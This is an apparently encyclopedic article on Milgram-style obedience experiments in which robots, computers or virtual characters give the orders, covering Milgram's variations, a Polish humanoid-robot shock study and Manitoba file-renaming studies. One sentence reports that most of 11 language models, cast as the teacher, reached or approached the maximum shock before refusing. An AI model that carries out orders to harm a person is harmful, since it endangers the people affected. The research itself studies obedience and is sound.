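# Obedience to Robots and Computers in Milgram-Style Experiments

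## Milgram's procedure and what changes when a machine gives the orders

The Milgram experiments were social psychology studies that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger, who was actually an actor and felt nothing. A scientist told the volunteers to keep raising the voltage, and Milgram recorded the point at which they refused. In the best-known versions, about two-thirds of them never refused. Since about 2013, researchers have run similar experiments with a robot, a computer or an animated character in the scientist's place, to see whether people obey it as they obey a human.

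That comparison depends on what exactly the human did, so the details of Milgram's procedure matter more here than they usually do.

### The baseline, step by step

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reported on 40 men aged 20 to 50, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, who had answered an advertisement or a letter about a study of memory. Each was paid $4.50 for coming and could keep it whatever happened afterwards. In the laboratory, each man met the experimenter, played by a high school biology teacher with a stern manner and a grey technician's coat. He also met a mild 47-year-old accountant who appeared to be a second volunteer but worked for Milgram.

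The experimenter explained that science knew little about how punishment affects learning, and that one man would teach while the other learned. The two men drew slips from a hat, both marked "Teacher", so the real volunteer always became the teacher and the accountant became the learner. The learner sat in the next room, strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist. When he asked about the shocks, the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

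The teacher then sat down at a shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The labels above them ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". To make the machine credible, the experimenter gave the teacher a real shock of 45 volts. The teacher read out pairs of words and then tested the learner on them. The learner gave scripted answers, about three-quarters of them wrong. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to announce the voltage, press the switch, and go one switch higher the next time.

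In the 1963 study, the learner never spoke during the test. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again after 315, then made no more sound and gave no more answers. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, describes the version that became the standard for later comparisons. In that version, the learner mentioned a slight heart condition beforehand, and his protests came from a tape. He grunted at 75 volts, said at 120 that it hurt, and at 150 demanded to be let out because his heart was bothering him. From 270 volts he screamed. At 300 he refused to answer any more, and after 330 he fell silent.

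Whenever a teacher balked, the experimenter replied with a "prod", a scripted sentence from a fixed sequence:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

The experimenter used a stronger prod only when the weaker one had failed, and he restarted the sequence each time the teacher balked again. If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the experimenter ended the session and Milgram classed the man as defiant. If the teacher pressed the last switch, marked 450 volts, three times, the experimenter also ended the session and Milgram classed the man as obedient. The experimenter made no threats, and teachers faced no penalty for leaving.

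In the 1963 study, 26 of the 40 men went to 450 volts. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the set-up had predicted, on average, that 1.2 per cent would go to the end. Few of the obedient men were at ease. Milgram saw them sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 broke into nervous laughter. Adding a spoken protest barely changed the result. When the learner shouted through the wall, 25 of 40 went to the end, and when he also complained of his heart, 26 of 40 did. These results are the source of the figure of about 65 per cent that later writers treat as the human norm.

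The protests did change where people stopped. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) reported where men stopped in the baseline condition with the heart complaint. Six of the 14 defiant men stopped after the 150-volt shock, when the learner demanded his release. Of the 33 men who continued past that point, 26 went to 450 volts. Later researchers could build a milder version that ends at 150 volts because of this pattern.

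One control shows that teachers gave strong shocks because they were ordered to. When Milgram let 40 teachers choose any switch, 38 never went beyond 150 volts, and the average shock was between the third and fourth switches, below the level at which the learner first grunted.

Milgram's figure of 65 per cent is a less reliable human baseline than it looks, though. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, point to tape recordings in which the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, which probably affected how far people went. They also note signs that many participants doubted the set-up, although Milgram wrote in 1963 that no one suspected the generator. Results also vary by chance. When Milgram used a gentler experimenter and a tougher-looking learner, full obedience fell from 26 of 40 to 20 of 40, and he judged that the change had made little difference. A robot that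 plays four recorded sentences and stops is therefore not closely comparable to a man who sometimes argued, and a gap of ten or fifteen points from Milgram's result is weak evidence about robots. A fair test needs its own human experimenter who follows the same script as the robot.

### Variations that bear on a machine

Several of Milgram's 23 conditions removed something that a human experimenter has and a machine may lack, such as a body in the room or a recognised rank.

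| What Milgram changed | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline with heart complaint | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Ordinary man proposes the shock levels | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Ordinary man whom the experimenter has put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0 of 20 (Haslam and colleagues count 4) |
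| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |

In the telephone condition, the experimenter explained the task in person, left, and gave the rest of his orders by phone. His title and university were the same, but only about a third as many teachers continued to the end as when he stayed in the room. Milgram also describes teachers who assured the experimenter that they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch. When a teacher refused to go on, the experimenter could often get him to resume by coming back into the room.

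The condition with recorded instructions is not among the numbered experiments in Milgram's book; Haslam and colleagues took its result from the Yale archive. Of the conditions in the 1960s series, it came closest to having a machine give the orders, and more than a third of the teachers obeyed up to 450 volts. Groups of 40 are too small to show that a recording produces more obedience than a live voice by telephone. But the results of both conditions suggest that a machine's embodiment, meaning whether it is physically present, shown on a screen or has no body at all, could matter a good deal.

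In the variation where an ordinary man gave the orders, an actor posed as another volunteer. The experimenter left on a pretext without saying which shocks to use, and the actor announced that he had thought of a good system, which was to raise the shock one step for each mistake. He insisted on it, but 16 of 20 teachers refused to keep following his orders. When he then offered to work the switches himself, almost all of those 16 protested, and five took physical action against him or the generator. One large man lifted the actor out of his chair and threw him into a corner. By contrast, teachers who defied the real experimenter stayed courteous.

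Milgram concluded that an order loses its force when it does not come from an authority. Haslam and colleagues doubt this because of another condition, which is missing from his book. In that condition, the experimenter authorized the actor to choose the shock levels before he left, and 11 of 20 teachers obeyed the actor to the end. They suspect that obedience collapsed in the better-known condition because the experimenter had left the levels to the teacher's discretion, and that the actor's lack of rank mattered little. Groups of 20 are too small to settle the question. This pair of results is perhaps the most useful in the series for thinking about machines, because a robot also has no rank of its own, but a human in charge can delegate authority to it.

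In one of Milgram's conditions, two experimenters in identical grey coats shared the instructions until 150 volts, when one told the teacher to go on and the other told him to stop. Of 20 teachers, one had already quit, 18 stopped at exactly that point, and one gave one more shock. Nothing the learner said in any condition had so abrupt an effect. Haslam and colleagues count four obedient teachers because they scored a second part of the condition. They reasoned that the first part ended at 150 volts and did not give everyone a chance to defy the order.

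Equal standing seems to have been essential. In a companion condition, one of two experimenters took the learner's place after a coin toss. In that role, his demands to be released carried no more authority than an ordinary learner's, and 13 of 20 teachers obeyed the colleague who still sat at the desk.

**Fellow teachers who refuse.** The volunteer worked beside two actors who posed as teachers. One refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210, and both stayed in the room. Of 40 volunteers, 36 defied the experimenter, compared with 14 of 40 in the baseline, and Milgram called this the most effective way he had found to undermine authority. Of those 36, 27 said afterwards that they would have stopped without the example, which is hard to believe when so few stopped in the baseline. When both actors instead obeyed without complaint, they had little effect, as 29 of 40 volunteers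 went to the end, compared with 26 who did so alone.

### Eight factors across 21 conditions

Each condition had only 20 or 40 participants, so comparing them in pairs is risky. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 of the 23 conditions, leaving out two in which continuing meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to 450 volts, well below the famous 65 per cent. They then coded each condition on 14 properties and ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each property changes the odds of an outcome when the others are held constant. Eight properties made a reliable difference. The percentages below are unadjusted rates of full obedience.

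- **Direct orders.** 49 per cent obeyed fully when somebody told them to raise the shocks, 12 per cent when the level was left open.
- **Consistency.** 20 per cent when two experimenters contradicted each other, 44 per cent otherwise.
- **Legitimacy.** Whether a scientist or a stand-in gave the orders.
- **Fellow teachers who refuse.** 10 per cent with them, 46 per cent without.
- **Nearness of the learner.** Obedience fell from 26 of 40, with the learner out of sight and silent, to 12 of 40 when the teacher had to hold his hand on a shock plate.
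- **A personal tie.** 15 per cent when the learner was a friend or relative, 44 per cent when he was a stranger.
- **Indirectness.** 93 per cent when the teacher read out the words and somebody else pressed the switch, 41 per cent when he pressed it himself.
- **Distance of the experimenter.** 33 per cent when he had left the room, 46 per cent when he stayed.

With the other factors held fixed, stand-ins got more obedience than scientists, the opposite of the expected effect of legitimacy. Haslam and colleagues warn that this result may be unreliable. It probably comes from how they coded the conditions. In both conditions with a stand-in, the experimenter had also left the room, so the regression in effect compares the stand-in who had been put in charge (11 of 20 obeyed) with a scientist on the telephone or on tape (24 of 80 together). A person in the room with borrowed authority may get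 more obedience than a scientist giving orders from a distance. The prestige of the place made no reliable difference, as 19 of 40 people obeyed to the end in a shabby office in Bridgeport with no visible link to Yale.

### Obedience, compliance and deference to judgement

Experiments with machines often count people who "did what the robot said", but this can include different kinds of behaviour that need separate names.

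- **Obedience** is doing what an authority orders although one would rather not, or thinks it wrong. One man in Milgram's baseline told the experimenter that he was not going to kill the learner, and then went on to 450 volts.
- **Compliance** is doing what someone asks, whether or not the one who asks has authority. A passer-by lends a stranger her phone because he asked nicely.
- **Deference to judgement** is adopting another's answer because one takes it to be better informed. A driver takes the turn that her navigation app suggests because she supposes that it has better traffic data; nobody has ordered her to.

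A practical test is whether the person still objects while acting. The driver stops deferring once she is sure she knows the road better, whereas the obedient man in the laboratory kept pressing switches while he objected.

Real cases, including Milgram's, mix obedience, deference and compliance. A water inspector in the telephone condition went to 450 volts believing that the learner might be dead. His obedience involved a large share of deference, since he explained afterwards that Yale knew what was going on: "They know more than I do." The 15-volt steps added an element of compliance. *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter by Uzelac and Yang with the same title as Milgram's book, lists the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one, among the possible reasons Milgram's teachers went so far.

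### The three parts a machine can play

Milgram's scene has an experimenter, a teacher and a learner, and researchers have tried machines in each part.

Studies that use a machine as the learner have mostly examined empathy and cruelty. In a 2008 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu, described in Improbable Research's *Abusing robots*, every participant followed instructions to shock a LEGO robot up to 450 volts while it played spoken protests. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a computer-generated woman as the learner in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*. Seventeen of the 23 people who saw and heard her gave all 20 shocks, showing signs of stress even though they knew she was not real.

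A machine can also receive the orders. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 language models, which are programs that generate text, in the teacher's role. They found that most of the models reached or approached the final shock level before refusing.

The subject here is the remaining arrangement, machine authority, in which a robot, computer or virtual character has a role that entitles it to give people instructions. The person at the switches is human, and another human has usually recruited and paid them, so it is hard to say whose orders the participant is following. Milgram met the same difficulty when he had an ordinary man give the orders. "Authority was hovering in the background", he wrote, because a scientist had set up the session before leaving it.

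Another difference is responsibility. The man who said he would not kill the learner asked at 375 volts whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said yes, and the man went on to the end. A robot can play the same answer, but no one can hold it to account afterwards. But Milgram's second prod, that the experiment requires the teacher to continue, attributes the demand to the experiment rather than to a person. Milgram thought some participants heard in those words a demand beyond any human command. One of them kept repeating "It's got to go on".

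## A robot orders electric shocks

Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland ran what is probably the closest copy of Milgram's experiment with a robot as the experimenter. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compares 20 people who took orders from a professor with 20 who took them from a humanoid robot. In each group, 18 people gave every shock they were told to give, and the researchers concluded that replacing the professor with a robot had made no difference.

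The result is good evidence that people will obey a robot in this setting, but much weaker evidence that they obey it as much as they obey a professor, because the groups were small and the experiment ended at 150 volts, a third of the way up Milgram's scale.

### Why the experiment ends at 150 volts

Milgram's volunteers suffered too much for a modern ethics committee to approve a full repeat. Elms (2009), commenting on the first close replication published in the United States for several decades, wrote that review boards had discouraged or prevented such work. Jerry Burger, who ran that replication, found a way around the problem in Milgram's data. Most of the men who continued past 150 volts went on to 450, so an experimenter can stop at 150, estimate how many participants would have gone to the end, and spare them the screams that follow.

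Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, tested 70 adults this way and found them only slightly less obedient than Milgram's men had been 45 years earlier. Psychologists call the shortened version the obedience-lite procedure. It is now the only version permitted in Poland, according to *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, a Science in Poland news report on the robot study. Researchers there may not go past the tenth switch and must look after participants' mental state afterwards.

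Because of this shortcut, the 90 per cent obedience rate in the Polish robot study is not comparable with Milgram's famous 65 per cent. Burger's reasoning concerns people who continue past 150 volts, but the robot study counted participants as fully obedient if they pressed ten switches, the last of which was the 150-volt switch itself. In Milgram's baseline with the heart complaint, 39 of 40 men pressed that switch, including 13 of the 14 who eventually defied him, so his obedience rate by the Polish standard would have been 98 per cent.

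### The procedure

The researchers screened out people who might know how Milgram's experiment worked. The robot followed a fixed pattern of behaviour that the researchers had designed, and Maj supervised the sessions. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes step by step how the same laboratory ran the procedure with a human professor. The robot sessions may have differed in some details.

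For the 2025 study, the researchers advertised on a website for people seeking extra work, offering 100 złoty (a little over $20) for taking part in research on memory. They turned away callers who had studied social sciences or seemed to know about psychological experiments. They also asked about health and wellbeing to exclude people who cope exceptionally badly with stress. Excluding these people is humane, but it may raise obedience, since Grzyb and Dolinski themselves think stress pushes people towards refusing.

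An actor of about 50 played the professor in charge and greeted each participant, while a second actor, about 30, posed as another volunteer. Participants received their money at the start, and heard or read at least three times that they could leave at any time and keep it. A rigged draw then made the second actor the learner, and he left to memorise eight pairs of syllables, such as "BA" and "BO".

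The shock generator copied Milgram's, including its English labels, which the professor read out in Polish. At the last two switches, he remarked that they didn't even bother using words there. After the usual sample shock, he attached electrodes to the learner's wrist while the participant watched.

The learner gave six correct answers. When he got the seventh syllable wrong, the professor told the participant to press the first switch, and a soft grunt came through the wall. The second and third shocks produced stronger grunts, and from the fourth onwards the learner cried out in pain, more loudly each time. The professor sat about three metres away and used Milgram's four prods if the participant hesitated. The fourth prod contradicts the promise that participants can leave at any time, which Grzyb and Dolinski think is one reason people who hear it tend to rebel.

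The laboratory made the procedure milder than Burger's in one respect by removing the learner's final demand to be let out. That demand made 150 volts a turning point for Milgram's men. Burger based his estimate on whether people continued after hearing it, and a participant who presses the tenth switch without hearing it has not faced that choice. If the robot sessions used the same script, their results cannot show how many people would follow a robot to 450 volts.

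Afterwards, a clinical psychologist asked participants whether they had believed the shocks were real, explained the deception, and apologised for it. Participants saw that the learner was unharmed and received a telephone number to call if they later wanted psychological help.

### What 20 people per group can show

Four people in the robot study refused to continue. Science in Poland reports that the two who defied the professor stopped at switches 7 and 9 (105 and 135 volts), and the two who defied the robot both stopped at switch 8 (120 volts). The averages are identical, but with only four people that means very little.

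A 95 per cent confidence interval shows roughly which true differences could have produced the observed one. When 90 per cent obey in each of two groups of 20, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 0.095. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The observed difference was zero, so the data are consistent with a robot getting anywhere from 19 points less obedience than a professor to 19 points more.

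Part of the upper half of that range is impossible, because a robot cannot get more than 100 per cent and the professor had 90. The simple formula works badly this close to the limit. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to extreme percentages, gives a slightly wider margin of about 21 points. With either method, the study could have shown a robot to be much weaker than a professor but had almost no room to show it to be stronger.

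The experiment could also have missed a substantial weakness in the robot's authority. If 75 per cent of people would obey a robot, a group of 20 would still contain 18 or more obedient people about one time in eleven. Since 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, the number obeying the robot would have had to fall to 11 for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* describes a file-renaming experiment by members of the same team in which 63 per cent obeyed a robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. An experiment with groups of 20 would usually fail to detect a difference of that size.

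The rate of obedience to the robot is more informative than the comparison. With 18 of 20 people obeying, the true rate is probably between about 70 and 97 per cent, so even the low end is a clear majority. Nobody in the study chose their own shock level, but when Milgram let his teachers choose, they averaged less than the fourth switch, so the robot's instructions very likely helped bring 18 people to the tenth. Maj told Science in Poland that, as far as the team knew, no earlier study had shown that people would harm another human when a robot told them to.

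### Other authorities in the same laboratory

By 2023, the team behind the robot study had been running obedience experiments in Wrocław for nearly a decade, with about 700 participants, according to Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*. The laboratory's later publications help show whether the 90 per cent obedience rate under the professor was a fluke.

*Authority knows no gender* (2025) found that the 80 participants in a laboratory experiment obeyed a male and a female professor almost equally. In the 2025 study by Grzyb and Dolinski, 40 participants only tested the learner, as in Milgram's experiment, and another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching him the syllables.

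| Who gave the orders | Participants | Obeyed fully |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, in the robot study | 20 | 90% |
| Robot | 20 | 90% |
| Male professor | 80 across both professors | 90% |
| Female professor | 80 across both professors | 88% |
| Professor, participant only tests the learner | 40 | 90% |
| Professor, participant has first taught the learner | 40 | 77.5% |

These results make the human baseline firmer. They do nothing for the robot's score, which still rests on 20 people.

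Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, varied the setting and stated purpose of the experiment instead. They recruited people online and used a smaller shock device connected to a computer. They ran sessions inside and outside a university, and presented the research to some participants as science and to others as marketing. Neither the place nor the stated purpose made a significant difference, and obedience stayed close to the level Milgram had found.

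Obedience was about the same whether a man, a woman or a robot gave the orders, and whether the study was for a university or for marketing. People may obey whoever acts as the experimenter. Or the procedure may be too short and too mild to distinguish one authority from another, since nearly everyone presses ten switches and differences would appear only later.

Burger's study gives some support to the second reading. Participants who watched an actor refuse to continue obeyed as often as those who saw nobody refuse. In Milgram's full procedure, two refusing teachers cut obedience to 4 of 40 participants. The comparison is loose because Burger used only one actor. Still, it is suspicious that a form of Milgram's most effective way of reducing obedience had no effect in the short version. The finding on prestige is less open to this doubt, because Milgram also found no reliable effect when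 he moved his full procedure to a shabby office.

The teaching experiment suggests that counting the professor's prods is a more sensitive measure than counting refusals. Nine of the 40 participants who had taught the learner refused, compared with 4 of the 40 who had not, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Grzyb and Dolinski read their odds ratio of 2.61 as a sign of a real difference, although its confidence interval of 0.73 to 9.32 included 1, which means no effect. They also counted how often the professor had to use a prod. The median was 0.5 for those who had taught the learner and 0 for the others, a significant difference (p = 0.025). A robot and a professor could likewise both get 90 per cent obedience even if one needed more prods, so comparing prods would be a better test of whether a robot gets people to obey as easily as a professor does.

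*Authority knows no gender* also had an online part, in which 793 people imagined themselves in front of the shock generator. According to PsyPost's *People will follow harmful orders regardless of an authority figure's gender*, half imagined a male professor and half a female one, and they said when they would stop. The larger sample helps less than its size suggests because people are bad at predicting obedience, as the forecasts of Milgram's psychology students showed.

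### Did participants believe in the shocks?

All of this assumes that participants thought they were hurting someone. If they suspected the shocks were staged, they were playing along when they pressed the switches, and their obedience to the robot would be much less worrying.

Doubt about whether participants believe the shocks are real goes back to Milgram's own data. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who had compared participants' belief in the shocks with the levels they chose. In 18 of 23 variations, those who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. In an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the experiments, most of the obedient participants said they had not thought the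 learner was really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims about* (2019). Perry concludes that people made commonsense judgements about a scenario that convinced some more than others.

There are good reasons not to dismiss the experiments altogether. A participant who believed he had just given a stranger 450 volts would have a strong motive to remember having doubts, so obedience may partly explain the reported disbelief. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue in *True believers* that widespread disbelief cannot easily explain how participants behaved in Milgram's experiments and the many replications, or what they said about the experience. According to *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, a Scientific American article Niemi co-wrote, obedient and disobedient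 participants reported similar levels of belief. This is compatible with the reanalysis if the difference in belief was small.

Slater's participants showed stress while shocking a woman they knew was computer-generated. The sweating and trembling that Milgram's defenders also cite is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that his participants believed the shocks were real. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes recordings in which obedient participants often read the next question over the learner's screams, leaving him little chance to answer. These participants may have thought the screams were fake, or found them unbearable.

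In the Polish laboratory's 2025 study, no participant said at the debriefing that they had doubted the shocks. This is some evidence that they believed the shocks were real, but some may have kept their doubts to themselves. They had mostly just done as they were told, and telling the psychologist they were suspicious would have meant admitting that they had spoiled the experiment.

The comparison between robot and professor depends mainly on whether both groups were equally likely to believe the shocks were real. If they were, doubts would inflate both obedience scores, but the comparison would still be valid. However, a robot that orders electric shocks may look more like a stunt than a professor does, or participants may assume that its designers would never let it injure anyone. Greater disbelief in the robot group could then make the two scores match even if people are more reluctant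 to obey a robot.

### Real shocks instead of a cover story

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar avoids the problem by making the shocks real. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, recruited 180 volunteers in pairs. One began as the "agent", who gives the shocks, and the other as the "victim". They swapped roles halfway through. They could choose who went first, which helped convince them that nothing was rigged. Before starting, Caspar raised the current step by step for each person until it was mildly painful but bearable.

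The agent sat alone and watched a live video of the victim's hand, which twitched with every shock. On each of 96 trials, a voice in the agent's headphones said either "give a shock" or "don't give a shock", and the agent pressed one of two buttons. The voice ordered a shock 64 times. Caspar counted how often agents refused those orders, which is a much finer measure than the point at which one of Milgram's teachers quit.

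She had needed to find a way to get people to disobey, because only 27 of about 800 volunteers in her earlier experiments had refused orders, and six of those had done so out of contrariness or to give extra shocks. In the new study, she varied whether agents heard a scientific reason for the task and whether they earned €0.05 per shock. Agents refused 43 per cent of the orders to shock when they were given no reason and 20 per cent when they were given one. They refused 45 per cent without payment and 25 per cent with it. In the variants that also let agents choose freely, they gave shocks on 32 per cent of the free trials, compared with 68 per cent of the trials under orders.

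The victim in Caspar's method really is in pain, but the stakes are lower than in Milgram's experiments because the victim has consented, the pain is mild, and the agent has felt it or soon will. Of 70 people who said they had not deliberately disobeyed, 17 explained that the shocks were tolerable. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an order is not obeying in the sense Milgram studied. Partners also tended to treat each other similarly (r = 0.51), so some agents may have been responding to how their partner had treated them.

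A machine could give the orders with almost no change to the equipment, because the voice in the headphones was already a recording. Caspar had recorded each sentence six times, with slight variations and the background noise of an intercom, so that agents would think she was speaking from another room. To test machine authority, researchers could tell some agents that a computer was choosing and giving the orders, and tell the rest that a person was. With 64 chances to refuse, even a modest difference between the two groups might show up, and disbelief in the shocks could not explain it.

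### Whose orders were they?

The other main objection to the robot study is that participants may have been obeying the people behind the robot rather than the robot itself, and using real shocks would not resolve this. Participants had come to take part in university research, and psychologists had arranged for a robot to run it. They could reasonably assume that a responsible human had approved every instruction and would step in if something went wrong.

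The prestige study partly answers this objection. If participants obeyed the robot because of the university's reputation, obedience should have dropped when the researchers moved outside the university or said they were doing marketing. It did not drop, but people still organised those sessions, so the result is evidence against the importance of prestige, not against the importance of human backing.

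I think a better reply is that the professor's authority was borrowed too. In the laboratory's 2025 study he was an actor with a script, and anyone playing that part depends on the institution for his authority. Robots in hospitals or warehouses will also have whatever authority their owners give them. People who obey a robot because they trust whoever installed it still do what it orders, and the harm is no smaller. But the objection does rule out the conclusion that people regard the robot itself as entitled to command.

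Participants in Milgram's experiments obeyed an ordinary man far more when the experimenter had put him in charge, so delegation could matter a good deal for a robot too. To test this, a human organiser could explicitly hand the decision to the robot in one condition. In another, the organiser could leave without mentioning shocks, and the robot would then start giving orders. In a third, the organiser could come back and say "stop" while the robot says "continue", and a fourth could reverse those orders. When Milgram's two experimenters disagreed, nearly everyone stopped at once. If participants stopped just as abruptly for the organiser but ignored the robot when it told them to stop, they would fairly clearly have been following the organiser's orders.

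## A robot or computer orders people to keep renaming files

People also resist harmless orders if the task is dull enough. Researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada replaced Milgram's shock task with renaming image files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When a man in a lab coat gave the orders, 86 per cent of participants continued to the end, compared with 46 per cent when a small robot gave them.

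In the Polish shock study, by contrast, participants obeyed the robot and the professor equally. But the Manitoba experiment that found a gap was very small, and a later paper appears to repeat its figures, so readers can easily count the same participants twice.

### The procedure

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, discusses its ethics and offers some guidelines for similar studies. Two of the team, James Young and Derek Cormier, later explained the experiment to a general audience in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014).

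The researchers told participants that the laboratory needed data for machine-learning systems, programs that learn from large numbers of examples, and asked for as much data as each person could give. The participant sat at a computer and changed the ending of each file name from .jpg to .png. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know how many batches there would be. At five seconds a file, the first four batches take 55 minutes and the fifth takes another 83, so hardly anyone could have reached the last one. The growing batches correspond to Milgram's rising voltages, because each completed step leads to a worse one.

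The researchers told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could stop when they felt they had given enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the words "you are in control" from the script. But when a participant tried to stop, the experimenter answered with the first of four prods, a polite request to continue because the team needed more data. The second prod was that there was still too little data, the third that it was essential to continue, and the fourth, like Milgram's second, that the experiment required it.

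The prods escalated and restarted in the same way as Milgram's, but the team left out his harshest one, that the participant had no other choice. The experimenter ended the session if the participant kept objecting, which according to IEEE Spectrum meant a fifth objection. Anyone still renaming files after 80 minutes counted as obedient.

Participants may have faced other chores after renaming files. *Aye, robot* (2014), from the university's news service, UM Today, also mentions singing in different pitches and clicking repeatedly on an icon. In the script, participants were invited to say when they wanted to "move on". If they expected another dull task next, they had less reason to quit this one.

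### A man and a robot, both named Jim

Half of the participants took orders from a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, who sat at another desk in the room. The other half took orders from a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. The actor and the robot were both called Jim.

The robot sat upright on a desk, looked around the room and made emphatic gestures when it delivered a prod. Someone in the next room controlled it, using both prepared and improvised replies. Robotics researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. To disguise the operator's delays, the researchers warned participants that the robot needed time to think, and a light on its chest blinked during the pauses. They introduced the robot as a highly advanced artificial intelligence that they were helping the engineering department test.

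Young and Cormier had expected people to obey the man and mostly ignore the robot, so the 46 per cent who obeyed it surprised them. Headlines overstated the result. UM Today announced that people would obey robots "as predictably" as humans, although the obedience rate for the man was nearly twice as high.

The rate of 46 per cent under the robot means that group had at least 13 people. The smallest nearly equal groups that fit both results are 14 people under the man, of whom 12 stayed, and 13 under the robot, of whom 6 stayed. With those numbers, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and one more obedient person in the robot's group would have made the difference non-significant. The experiment is fair evidence that the man had more authority, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, by Newcombe's method,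 of about 4 to 65 percentage points.

The two Jims also differed in ways besides one being human and the other a robot. The human was an adult in a lab coat who could talk freely, while the robot was knee-high, slow to answer and limited to a narrower range of replies, and its operator sat next door. In Milgram's experiments, far fewer people obeyed when the experimenter left the room, so people may have obeyed the robot less partly because no human authority was at the desk. Cormier and colleagues' *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), an earlier version of the study, reports only that people were less obedient "to our particular robot than to a human".

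The experiment had only these two conditions, so it does not show how long people would rename files if nobody pressed them to go on. Milgram's free-choice control provided that comparison for shocks. The prods still seem to have had some effect because, according to the paper, people stayed with the robot even after indicating that they wanted to quit.

### How people resisted

Participants bargained with the robot as they might have with a person. Young and Cormier wrote for the World Economic Forum that people argued with it, proposed compromises and tried to persuade it with logic, but that many kept working anyway. Many reminded it that they were free to leave, then stayed. This is obedience in the strict sense, because they said they would rather stop but did as they were told.

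The hidden operator probably helped to keep these arguments going, because he or she could improvise replies to participants who thought they were reasoning with a machine. A robot limited to four recorded sentences would have given them much less to argue with. It is hard to say whether people would also have obeyed it less, because a machine that ignores every argument may wear people down or may convince them that it doesn't work.

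Some participants said afterwards that the robot might have been broken, but they had carried on. Deference to the robot's judgement cannot explain this, because a person who thinks a machine is faulty does not trust its judgement over their own. They may have continued out of politeness or caution, or because they assumed the people who arranged the session wanted the files.

Cormier and colleagues offer some support for that last possibility. In a passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes, they suggested that participants may shift the role of authority from the robot to a person.

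Chang, Rea and colleagues go further in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, arguing that the Manitoba robot had no authority of its own because a human researcher first had to introduce it as the experimenter. In this report's terms, its authority was delegated. The cover story strengthens this reading, because participants believed they were helping to test the robot and may have put up with its demands as a favour to the engineers.

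Delegation helps explain why anyone obeyed the robot, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap in obedience between the robot and the man. The man was an actor whose authority also came from the laboratory, so if participants had cared only about the institution behind the orders, they should have obeyed both Jims at about the same rate.

### A disc, a server and a remote-controlled robot

If the Nao did badly because it was small and childlike, a machine with a different body might do better. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015), in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, tested this with the same tedious task. Besides the Nao, they used a Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner) and a computer server fitted with a voice and lights. They also varied whether participants believed the robot was autonomous or remotely controlled by a person.

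Of the 32 participants, 44 per cent kept renaming files to the end, which the abstract rounds up to half. The researchers found no effect of the machine's body or apparent autonomy on obedience.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared machines with a human in a series of experiments. Obedience rates were 86 per cent for the human, 50 per cent for the server, 46 per cent for the Nao and 38 per cent for the disc.

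The article almost certainly combines the 2013 and 2015 rounds of research, so its human and Nao results are not a replication of the 2013 experiment. The first two figures are identical to those of 2013, and Cormier is a co-author. The results for the disc and the server fit groups of eight, with three and four people obeying, and four groups of eight make up the 32 participants of 2015. That leaves 7 obedient people among the 16 who had a Nao, or 44 per cent. The 46 per cent must therefore come from other people, and the 13 from 2013 fit exactly.

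The table counts each group once. The numbers of people are reconstructed from the percentages.

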